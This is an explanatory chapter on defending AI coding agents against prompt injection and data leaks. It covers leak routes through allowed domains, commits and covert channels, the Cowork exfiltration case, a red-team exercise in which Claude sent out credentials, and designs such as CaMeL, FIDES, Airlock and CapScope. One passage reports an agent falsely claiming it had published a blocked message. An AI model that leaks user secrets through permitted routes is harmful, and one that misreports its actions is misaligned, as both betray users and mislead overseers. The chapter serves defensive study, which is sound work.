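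A reviewer from another company is more independent. In the CyberDual tests, GPT-6-Sol caught 69% of the attacks that Sonnet 5 had missed, so the two together would have missed only about 4% of all attacks. Only 28 attacks, or 2.6%, were missed by all three reviewers. The attackers in these tests were capable agents with time to prepare and test each vulnerability, so a change caused by one planted passage may be easier to catch.

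### Independent tests, small changes and a second source

A test is independent if the agent can't edit it and the person who wrote it didn't rely on the agent's account of what the code should do. In the date library, the build server could run the tests from before the change against the new code. The old test for the 100-year limit would fail, and a person would have to decide whether the project had really dropped the limit. This takes little work because the tests already exist. But old tests can't catch changes in behavior they never covered, such as a delay that occurs on only one day of the year.

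Keeping changes small makes it easier to see what doesn't belong. For example, making a date range include its last day might take one changed line, so a reviewer who expected that would probably question a second edit and a deleted test. Keeping changes small helps less when the harmful part is in a line that the task requires, because a wrong refund or a replaced signing key doesn't make the change any longer.

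The best way to check a fact is usually to consult a second, independent source. The developer could compare the altered holiday with a government calendar, recalculate a total from the original invoices, or look in the project's history for who added the limit and why. Two websites that agree may not be independent, since both may have copied the same error, and a summary by the same agent adds no new evidence.

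Some results have no convenient second source to check them against. If an agent summarizes 100 customer complaints, a person can confirm the summary only by going back to the complaints, and someone who reads all of them has gained little from the agent. Reading ten at random is a reasonable compromise. If the summary misrepresents 20 of the complaints, the sample has about a 90% chance of including at least one of them. If an attacker hides a single complaint, the sample has only a 10% chance of including it.

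## Data that leaves through permitted routes

A limit on what an agent can write doesn't stop a hijacked agent from reading private data, which it could then send to a stranger. Someone who doubts an agent's summary of 100 complaints can reread the complaints and correct it, but they can't take back complaints the agent has already sent.

Codex and Claude Code let sandboxed commands read almost the whole computer by default, so the agent in the date library example can read the developer's login key even though it can't change it. The agent can then leak the key if the sandbox permits even one way to send data out.

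### Four ways out

The most obvious way for data to leave is through an allowed web address that accepts uploads. Sites for sharing code, storing files and reporting errors all accept them, and developers have ordinary reasons to allow these sites. Anthropic warns that allowing a domain as broad as GitHub's can create a path for data to leave.

An agent can also leak a secret in a code change it pushes. If it is allowed to push commits to a public project, anyone can read what it puts in them. Deleting the secret in a later commit doesn't help much, because the project's history still contains it.

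The agent may not need network access to leak a key. It can copy the key into a test file, where it looks like sample data, and the developer may publish the file with the next release. The sandbox allows the copy because it is an ordinary write inside the workspace.

Finally, whatever the agent reads goes to the company that runs the model, with or without a sandbox. That company usually isn't the attacker, but sending it a hospital's records or code under a strict license may break a rule even without prompt injection.

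### An allowed address and a stranger's account

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs its commands in a virtual machine that blocks most web addresses. The virtual machine has to allow Anthropic's own address because Cowork needs it to work. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed in January 2026, two days after Cowork's release, how an attacker could use that exception to steal files.

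In PromptArmor's demonstration on Claude Haiku, the user connected a folder of confidential property files and uploaded a document containing hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent used the key to upload a loan estimate to that account, and no approval prompt appeared. The attacker could then ask Claude questions about the file. In another test, PromptArmor got Opus 4.5 to leak files the same way, but it gives no success rates for either model.

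Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, explains why this worked. The network proxy let the request through because its destination was on the list of allowed addresses. Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant", because allowing an address allows everything that can be done there. In this case, that included uploading files to any Anthropic account.

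Anthropic added another proxy inside the virtual machine, which passes requests to Anthropic only if they carry the token issued to that machine. The check had to be on the user's side because Anthropic's servers couldn't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. This fix covers only one address, but an allowlist can contain many. *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents in restricted environments, used a list of 205 domains adapted from the default for Claude Code's cloud version.

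Another approach is to check the recipient. *Environment Steering* (2026), which proposes controls on where an agent's data can flow, recommends restricting which account or person can receive a message and never scanning its contents. A scan can block a legitimate message that happens to contain a protected value. If the user's request names the recipient and the agent can send to nobody else, private data can't go directly to an attacker, whatever the message contains.

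This works well for an email to one person, but less well for a comment on a public issue, because the attacker can read the comment too. The user may also want the recipient to receive a report but not the other data the agent can read.

### Checking what a message contains

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested agents on tasks such as uploading a status report to an approved service. In some attacks, planted text got the agent to send secrets to that service. The table shows their larger set of tests, where harm means a leak or a change to a protected file.

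| Arrangement | Harmful runs, out of 36 attacks | Completed runs, out of 24 ordinary ones |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 12 | 24 |
| Rules on tool calls | 6 | 24 |
| Sandbox with no network | 0 | 12 |
| Rules and sandbox, with an outside program that delivers approved requests | 4 | 24 |
| The same, with a check for known secrets | 2 | 24 |

Cutting off the network prevented every leak, but all 12 ordinary runs that needed an upload failed. The outside program restored the uploads but let four leaks through. The last arrangement refused any upload that contained a complete line from the files holding secrets, and an attack got past it twice by sending only part of a line. Both leaks came from repeats of the same test, and the study used a single small model, so the percentages matter less than the reason for the failure.

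The two of Commey's 74 attacks that got past ZTAC exploited the same weakness. Both sent a disguised access key to an allowed address. *Names Are Not Objects* explains that ZTAC scans each outgoing request for the usual formats of passwords and keys. Two more attacks succeeded when Commey removed the part of the scan that covers web addresses and headers, so the scan does help. But to stop every leak, it would have to recognize every form that the recipient could turn back into the key, and the number of such forms is unlimited. Commey concludes that such scans catch only careless or word-for-word leaks.

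Listing the permitted messages is a stronger defense than listing the forbidden ones. Singh and Srinivasa tested a rule that allowed only a fixed status message, with or without a fixed public attachment. The rule blocked both attacks, but it also blocked both legitimate uploads because the line break in them was written differently. After each refusal, the agent falsely reported that it had published the message. A revised rule that accepted several ways of writing the line break allowed both legitimate uploads and still blocked both attacks. The approach worked because the researchers knew in advance exactly what the message should contain.

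### Lampson's confinement problem

This problem is much older than AI agents. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer who lets someone else's program work on private data can keep it from passing the data to the program's owner. With a hijacked agent, the developer is in the customer's position and the attacker is in the owner's.

Lampson sorted the ways out into three groups:

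- **Storage**, such as a file that the program writes and its owner reads later.
- **Legitimate channels**, which the program needs for its job. Lampson's example is the bill for the service, because the owner has to receive a copy and the program could hide information in it.
- **Covert channels**, which nobody meant to carry information. For example, a program can vary how heavily it loads the computer, and another program can measure the effect.

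Blocking network connections therefore closes only some of the routes by which data can leave. Forbidding the program to call any other program, including the operating system, would close them all, but Lampson considered this quite impractical. The alternative is "masking", in which the customer determines everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. This is possible for a bill because the customer can calculate the amount from published prices. Singh and Srinivasa's fixed message does much the same for an upload.

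For most of an agent's work, developers can't check the output against a known correct text, because a developer who knew exactly what the repaired code should be wouldn't need the agent. If a report has 128 places where either of two wordings would do, the choices can encode a 128-bit key while every sentence reads normally. Scanning is still worthwhile because an attacker would probably try something much simpler first, but no inspection of the report could guarantee that it contains no secret.

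Lampson's less demanding option was to accept some leakage and limit the amount. A bill in a fixed format might leak only a few bits or tens of bits, whereas a code change can carry thousands.

### Keeping secrets away from the agent

It is easier to keep a secret from an agent than to stop the agent from passing it on after reading it. In OpenAI's Codex, users can make chosen files unreadable and still let the agent write in the workspace. In Claude Code, a permission rule against reading a file applies to both the built-in file-reading tool and sandboxed commands. Blocking the file only in the sandbox's settings doesn't stop the built-in tool from reading it.

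In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did this in 24 of 25 repeats. The model's defenses are designed to catch actions the user didn't ask for, but this request came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file or network access would have stopped the theft.

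Some jobs need a key, and a credential proxy lets the agent use one without having it. Claude Code's proxy, for example, replaces a placeholder with the real key outside the sandbox. OpenAI recommends this kind of proxy for credentials to other companies' services.

In Anthropic's version, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic to find the placeholder. It replaces the placeholder with the key in requests to any allowed server, unless the user limits the key to particular ones. On Linux, if the user asks Claude Code to hide part of a file and it can't find that part, by default it leaves the whole file readable.

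A credential proxy hides the key from the agent, but a hijacked agent can still misuse some of the access the key grants. If the agent sends a request to download private data, the proxy will add the key because the destination is approved, which makes the proxy another confused deputy.

Tokens that have few rights and expire quickly reduce this risk. Cowork gives each session its own token, which has fewer rights than the user's and can be revoked separately. Expiry after an hour stops someone who finds the token in a log the next day, but not a program that uses it immediately.

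If a job doesn't need the network, the safest option is to give the agent no network access. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists the loss of code or secrets among the risks of enabling internet access for Codex's cloud tasks. It recommends allowing only the necessary domains and types of request. Limiting request types helps because downloading a dependency usually requires a different type from uploading a file.

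### A file that only the compiler may read

Sometimes the agent can't do its job unless another program reads the secret. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes such a case from research on fluid flow. The agent edits a simulation program, builds it and uses the error messages to correct its edits. Some source files contain unpublished or licensed models that must not reach the AI provider, but the compiler needs those files to build the program.

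Roy listed 15 ways the files could reach the agent and worked out which ones Claude Code's permission rules and sandbox covered. Two were covered by both, the sandbox alone covered seven, the permission rules alone covered one, and neither covered the other five. Those five all went through something the agent was allowed to use, such as version control or the compiler, which can print a file as well as compile it. Roy tested only two of the 15 routes and inferred the rest from the documentation and settings, so the table shows what the rules and sandbox could cover, not how often they would stop an attack.

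A rule can specify a file, a command or an account, but not which program will use the file's contents. The operating system treats the compiler as a process that the agent started under the same account, so an exception for the compiler also applies to the agent. Roy's list of forbidden commands grew from 14 rules to 586 over five weeks and still left the compiler route open.

A broker could get closer by keeping the protected files under a separate account, building whichever version of the code the agent named, and returning a filtered result. If the result were only "passed" or "failed", the agent couldn't correct its edits. A full error message would help, but it may quote the protected line. The finished program also contains the models' numerical constants, so data could still leave through Lampson's legitimate channel even with a perfect rule about who may open the file. Roy accepts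 the error messages as a limited leak and thinks a broker suits files that rarely change.

### Airlock

Read limits and credential proxies work only while the agent can't bypass the software that enforces them. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent in one virtual machine and the enforcing software in another, and uses the processor's hardware to isolate the two from each other and from the host. The agent's machine has no usable network or disk of its own. All its requests go to the second machine, which checks them, adds real credentials for approved destinations and keeps a log.

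Even if an attacker controls the agent's whole machine, including its kernel, Airlock guarantees that the file and network rules still apply and that the agent can't read the stored credentials directly or alter the log. The host can't read or change the traffic between the agent's machine and the Airlock machine. If the attacker also takes over the Airlock machine, the rules and credentials are no longer protected, but log entries already saved to an outside ledger survive.

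These guarantees depend on the processor, its firmware and the Airlock machine's software working correctly, and on the user choosing suitable rules. They don't rule out every covert channel, and they exclude misuse of authorized services, which would include the Cowork upload because it went to an allowed address. Airlock is therefore a strong defense against sandbox escapes but offers limited protection when an agent uses a permitted route.

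The researchers ran 12 agent tasks six times each. Airlock raised the average time per task by 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, and the log raised it to 95.0 seconds. The agents spent most of each task waiting for the model, but local work took a third longer, and large transfers between the two machines ran at less than half the usual speed. No commercial processor had the required Arm features yet, so the researchers used a board that imitates them in software, and the slowdown may differ on real hardware.

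Most of the log's overhead comes from making each new encrypted connection wait about a quarter of a second until the ledger has saved a record of it. Abdollahi and colleagues explain that "a connection cannot be undone". File operations don't have to wait.

### Leaks and file damage

Lampson noted that when a program does its job badly, the customer has the wrong results as evidence, but a leak generally leaves no sign. Logs may not reveal it either. According to Anthropic, after a leak through an approved service, the log contains only an authorized request that worked.

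In the holiday example, the developer found the wrong date because a customer complained on day 10, and could then correct it. If the agent had also uploaded the developer's login key, nothing would have failed, so nobody would have complained. Restoring a snapshot wouldn't have helped either, because that doesn't delete the attacker's copy of the key.

The developer can replace a stolen key, which makes the old one useless, but the attacker may have used it before the developer learns of the theft. Nobody can replace a patient's medical history or make an unpublished model secret again. File damage was also permanent in 40% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell, but a backup made beforehand would have prevented much of that loss. Because a backup can't protect a secret, the developer must keep secrets out of the agent's reach. In the date library, this hardly hinders the repair,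 which needs only the project folder and the tools that run its tests.

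## Separating untrusted reading from the power to write

An agent can repair the date library without the developer's login key, but it has to read the project's files, including one that contains the planted passage, and change some of them. Several designs assume that such a passage will sometimes fool the model, and they limit what a fooled model can affect.

### Biba's integrity model

Kenneth Biba worked out the basic rules in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. In the best-known version, every program and every file has an integrity level, which reflects how far people can rely on it. If *i*(*p*) is the level of a program *p* and *i*(*f*) is the level of a file *f*, the two rules are:

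- No reading down: *p* may read *f* only if *i*(*f*) ≥ *i*(*p*). This keeps unreliable data from influencing a reliable program.
- No writing up: *p* may write *f* only if *i*(*f*) ≤ *i*(*p*). This keeps an unreliable program from changing reliable data.

Suppose the documentation page has level 1, because strangers can edit it, and the source code has level 2. The agent needs a level of 1 or lower to read the page and 2 or higher to edit the code. No level meets both conditions, so an agent that does both breaks one of the rules.

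Biba also described a looser policy, the low-water mark. A program *p* may read any file *f*, but if *i*(*f*) is lower than *i*(*p*), the program's level drops to *i*(*f*). Under this policy, the agent could edit the code until it opened the documentation page, and after that it could edit only level 1 files.

Either policy would stop the planted passage from changing the code, but it would also prevent the repair if the agent had to read the page first.

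### Six patterns for agents

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) applies a similar principle to language models. Once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six ways to build such an agent, each of which makes it less able to handle arbitrary tasks.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
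|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | Nothing through those results |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads untrusted text | Change what goes into a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make the answer about its own document wrong |
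| Dual LLM | A planning model never reads untrusted text, and a reading model has no tools | Make the reading model return wrong values |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program before it reads untrusted text | Change the values the program works with |
| Context minimization | The system turns the user's prompt into a query and then removes the prompt, in case it contains pasted instructions | Influence the query |

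Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that two of the best-known research systems, CaMeL and FIDES, implement it.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, writes its program of actions in advance and tracks where each value came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a meeting reminder, and Bob's address is somewhere in a chat channel.

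1. A privileged model receives the request but none of the chat messages. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that reads the channel, finds Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. To find the address, the interpreter gives the messages to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The interpreter stores the answer without showing it to the privileged model.
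4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, the values and their tags, and either allows or denies the call.

CaMeL trusts the user's request, the system prompt, the interpreter, the policies and the results of some tools. A planted chat message can't add a step, because the program is already complete. It could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, but the tag would show that the address came from a channel where other people can write. A policy could then block the reminder. But Bob's real address would have the same tag, so this policy would also block the legitimate request.

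*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the forged GitHub comments described earlier, shows this drawback in an outside test of CaMeL. The test ran GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Ordinary planted instructions succeeded only 0.2% of the time even without an added defense, so they reveal little about CaMeL. A set of 108 attacks that disguised false data as trusted data, such as the name of an email's sender, was a more useful test.

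Without an added defense, 49.1% of these attacks succeeded. CaMeL's separation of the two models reduced this to 25.0%. Turning on the policies reduced it only to 23.1%, because a bug dropped the tags when the quarantined model extracted a value. A strict version of CaMeL stopped all 108 attacks but completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent.

The strict version also tracks information that leaks through the program's choices. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains why ordinary tags can miss this. If a program takes one branch when a private note contains a 1 and another when it doesn't, someone who can observe the branch learns whether the note contains a 1, even though no tagged value has left. Planted text can also exploit branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) studied agents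 that operate a computer through its screen. Attackers could make the model that interpreted the screen misread it, so that the agent took a branch they preferred, such as one leading to a malicious website. The branch was already in the plan, so the attack added no steps.

*ATrust* (2026) tested CaMeL with an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and also found that it gave strong protection but greatly reduced the number of tasks the agent completed. CaMeL cut the attack success rate to zero in three of AgentDojo's four environments. Under attack, the agent completed 37.0% of the user's tasks with CaMeL, compared with 61.5% without a defense. In the travel environment, completion fell from 55% to 5% even without attacks.

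### Attacks that change only the text

CaMeL can't be relied on to stop an attack that changes only the content of a text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who include three of CaMeL's creators (Edoardo Debenedetti, Daniel Fabian and Florian Tramèr), use it as their example of the "code then execute" design pattern. In one case, an agent writes a program that reads the user's calendar, formats the day's schedule and emails it to the user's boss. The researchers say that a prompt injection in the calendar could still alter the content of the email. The program runs as planned and the email goes to the right person, but the schedule in it may be false.

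A similar gap appeared in TACIT, a related design that *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) tested on AgentDojo. A user asked the agent to book one hotel, and a planted review recommended another. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, including the planted one. The policy allowed this because hotel reviews are public and the user may read them. The paper attributes this result to the benchmark's scoring. That explanation is reasonable for a quoted review, but the user still received the attacker's recommendation.

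This gap matters a great deal for a coding agent, because source code is text. If the fixed program writes the repaired function to its usual file, planted text can change the function without adding a step or changing the file's location. A policy could reject code that depends on untrusted files, but in the date library that would reject almost any repair.

### FIDES

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and other Microsoft researchers present FIDES, which lets an agent choose its next action as it works and uses labels to limit each choice. Each piece of data has an integrity label, either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which is the set of people who may read it.

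As in the provenance gate for agent memory, anything made from several sources inherits their labels, so one untrusted source makes the result untrusted. Only people who may read every source may read the result. If Ann, Ben and Cal may read one document, and Ben, Cal and Dee may read another, the readers of a text that combines them are

{Ann, Ben, Cal} ∩ {Ben, Cal, Dee} = {Ben, Cal}.

The system trusts the user's request, the models, the system message and the descriptions of the tools. It then works as follows:

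1. A tool returns data with labels. In an email, for example, the time of arrival might be trusted and the body untrusted.
2. If an item is less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name.
3. The planner chooses its next action. It can pass a variable to a tool without reading what is in it.
4. If the planner needs information from a variable, it can have a quarantined model process the contents and store the answer in another variable. It can also open a variable, but this lowers the label of the whole conversation, much as in Biba's low-water mark policy.
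5. Before a tool call runs, FIDES checks the labels. Untrusted text must not have influenced the choice of a consequential action, and private data may go only to its permitted readers.

The quarantined model can also give a restricted answer, such as a yes or no when the planner needs to know whether any of three emails contains a meeting request. An attacker could make the answer wrong, but a yes or no cannot contain an instruction, so a policy can let the planner read it and continue. The main test did not include restricted answers because few AgentDojo tasks needed them.

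That test used 97 user tasks and GPT-4o, an older model. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agents completed when they were not under attack. It also shows how many injections succeeded in a separate test, after the researchers checked the results by hand.

| Arrangement | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
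| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, no label checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

FIDES needed the label checks to block attacks, and 21 got through without them. The variables mostly helped the agent complete tasks under the checks. Averaged over the four environments, FIDES with checks completed about 50% of tasks, compared with 42% for an ordinary agent with checks and 84% for an unprotected one. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks doubled to 16 percentage points.

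The zeros depend partly on what counts as an attack. The benchmark recorded three successes against FIDES with checks. Costa and colleagues excluded cases where the policy had blocked the action or deliberately allowed it, or where the attack changed a text without affecting the agent's actions or revealing private data. They acknowledge that a planted email could make the quarantined model produce an empty summary, which the agent would then send. An observer could also still infer information from the order or timing of tool calls, and FIDES needs somebody to label the data correctly.

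### Why coding is hard for these designs

Many of the failed banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Opening the file made the conversation untrusted, so FIDES blocked the payment. The researchers regard this as the intended result, since the system can't distinguish a genuine bill from an attacker's.

Coding tasks almost always have the same difficulty. Costa and colleagues call a task data dependent if the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads. Only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks are data dependent, compared with 43.8% of its banking tasks. An agent fixing a bug usually can't decide which line to change until it has read the error message and the code. A program written in advance could include a step for reading the code, but it couldn't specify the fix.

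In the safest design Beurer-Kellner and colleagues considered for a coding agent, a quarantined model converts untrusted code and documentation into a formal list of functions, with strict limits such as 30 characters per name. The coding agent receives this list but never the original text. The conversion probably removes any injected instructions, but it also removes explanations and examples. The list might be enough for an agent that only calls a date library from another program, but an agent that has to repair the library needs the code itself.

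A strict rule can block harmless work. In a small experiment, *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 harmless coding jobs that started from an issue on a project's website. A simple trusted-or-untrusted rule rejected ten of them. The paper's own system allowed all 12 jobs and blocked all 12 multi-step attacks in the same test. It has four levels of trust, including one for material derived from untrusted text, which can still run in isolated tests. A company led the work and evaluated its own system, so others need to confirm the perfect score. The simple rule's failure is easier to believe, because nearly every job of this kind starts with text from a stranger.

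### CapScope

Bouras and colleagues avoid the problem by letting agents read the project and limiting the tools each agent can use afterward. Their system, CapScope, is part of the harness and works in four steps:

1. Before any agent opens a project file, a separate model call receives the developer's request and the names of the project's files. It proposes the permissions that the whole task will need. Ordinary code checks the proposal and freezes it as an upper limit.
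2. A coordinating agent divides the work among other agents. In the researchers' test, a runner runs the failing tests, a patcher edits the code and a verifier runs the tests again.
3. The coordinator requests permissions for each of these agents. The harness removes any that exceed the upper limit and stores the rest where no model can change them.
4. Before each tool call, the harness checks the permissions of the agent that made it.

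A permission pairs a kind of effect (reading, writing or executing) with a test of the tool's arguments, such as whether a file is in the source folder. An agent may call a tool only if one of its permissions matches the tool's effect and the arguments pass that permission's test. Planted text can influence which tool an agent calls and with what arguments, but it can't expand any agent's permissions beyond the limit that the harness set before the agents read anything.

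In the earlier example of the signing key, the planted message is in a test's output. The runner receives the message but has no permission to write, which follows Biba's rule against writing up, so the harness blocks the runner's attempt to replace the key. A single policy for the whole task couldn't prevent the replacement, because it would have to allow writing for the repair.

CapScope treats the developer's request, the developer's private settings, the system prompt and the harness as trusted. File names can also influence the initial permissions, but the researchers did not test attacks through them. They compared CapScope with the unrestricted agents described earlier and with two other setups. They ran three trials for each combination of five projects and five places for the planted text.

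| Permissions | Planted action carried out, out of 75 runs | Repairs completed, out of 75 runs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
| One policy for the task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list made almost no difference because the planted actions were ordinary, such as writing a project file or running one of the project's utilities. Under CapScope, the model still attempted the planted action in 34 runs, so the improvement came mainly from the harness, not from a more careful model. All three successful attacks used the instruction file that the harness loads automatically. Such attacks can succeed when an agent has broader permissions than it needs, or when the planted text influences how the coordinator describes a job and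 which permissions it requests.

The protection reduced the number of completed repairs only slightly but added a lot of time. Of the seven runs that failed, two lacked a write permission they needed, and two failed because the runner worked out the correct edit but the job never reached the patcher. The other three had working code but ran out of time. Agents often repeated a refused call, which probably explains part of the delay. A developer watching could have stopped them.

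One of the five projects had almost the same bug as the date library, an off-by-one error in a range of dates. But the test doesn't show whether CapScope would protect the repair itself, because an attack counted only if it left a marker that an honest repair would never create. The patcher reads the source code and may write to it, so a comment planted there could persuade it to repair the function badly, and CapScope would allow that edit. CapScope also lets search commands read beyond an agent's assigned files, and an approved test command can run any code in the project. Bouras and colleagues therefore recommend using it with a sandbox. The projects were also very small, and a large job would probably need permissions that are harder to predict.

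### A disposable copy and a patch

The developer of the date library can apply much of this with an ordinary agent. For example, the agent could work on a copy of the project and be allowed to return only a patch, which is a list of lines to add, remove or change.

1. A program outside the sandbox copies the project into a new virtual machine. It leaves out passwords and other private files, and gives the agent's tools no network access.
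2. The agent reads, edits and tests the copy as it likes.
3. When the agent has finished, a program outside the virtual machine compares the copy with the original, saves the differences as a patch and deletes the virtual machine.
4. A filter checks which files the patch would change. For this repair, it allows only the file that contains the function.
5. A clean machine, also without secrets or network access, applies the patch to the original project and runs the original tests.
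6. The developer reads the patch and decides whether to accept it.

The agent and its copy of the project both have low integrity, so the agent can read and write there without breaking either of Biba's rules. The patch also has low integrity, so something has to justify raising its level before it enters the real project. The filter and the tests provide part of that justification. A program that compares file names is a good choice for the filter because text in the documentation can't change how it behaves.

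The outside program must treat the copy as plain data when it makes the comparison in step 3. If it ran Git with the copy's settings, a hijacked agent could run code on the host by changing those settings. The program should use the original project's Git data or not use Git at all, and it should reject any link the agent has created.

A list of permitted files suits this filter better than a list of forbidden ones, which always misses something, and the task needs so few files that the permitted list is easier to write. As in CapScope, the list has to exist before the agent reads the project. If the repair turns out to need a new dependency or a different build setting, the developer can make that change by hand. A list of forbidden files could start with the default rules in *Names Are Not Objects*, which cover instructions for the build server, shell scripts, some of Git's settings, and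 the folders that configure editors and agents. The developer would have to add instruction files such as the one at the top of the project.

On the clean machine, the tests, their settings and the program that runs them must all come from the original project. Even then, the repaired function usually runs in the same process as the tests, so hostile code in the function could interfere with the tests and make them pass when they should fail.

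The next table shows how this arrangement affects the harms from the running example, assuming that the virtual machine, the filter and the clean machine work as intended.

| What a hijacked agent does | Result |
|---|---|
| Deletes or encrypts the project | Only the copy is lost |
| Changes the holiday file | The filter rejects the patch |
| Adds an editor setting that starts a program | The filter rejects the patch |
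| Adds a rule to the instruction file | The filter rejects the patch |
| Looks for the developer's login key | The key isn't in the copy |
| Removes the 100-year limit and its test | The filter rejects the patch because it changes a test |
| Removes only the 100-year limit | The original test fails |
| Adds a flaw that no original test covers | The flaw reaches the developer |
| Gives false reasons for its change | The false reasons reach the developer |
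| Reads private material in the project | The model's provider receives it |

The arrangement prevents most of the damage that a hijacked agent can do to the developer's computer before anyone accepts the patch. The main remaining danger is a flaw in the function the developer asked the agent to repair. If the developer accepts the patch, the flawed code will run on their computer and in other people's software, with the permissions of whatever program includes it. Reviewers may catch such a flaw, but reviewers in the experiments described earlier often missed defects.

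The filter also gives little protection on some tasks. If the developer asks the agent to update the list of holidays, the patch has to change the holiday file. A wrong date would then pass the filter and probably the original tests, so the developer would still need to check the dates against an independent source.
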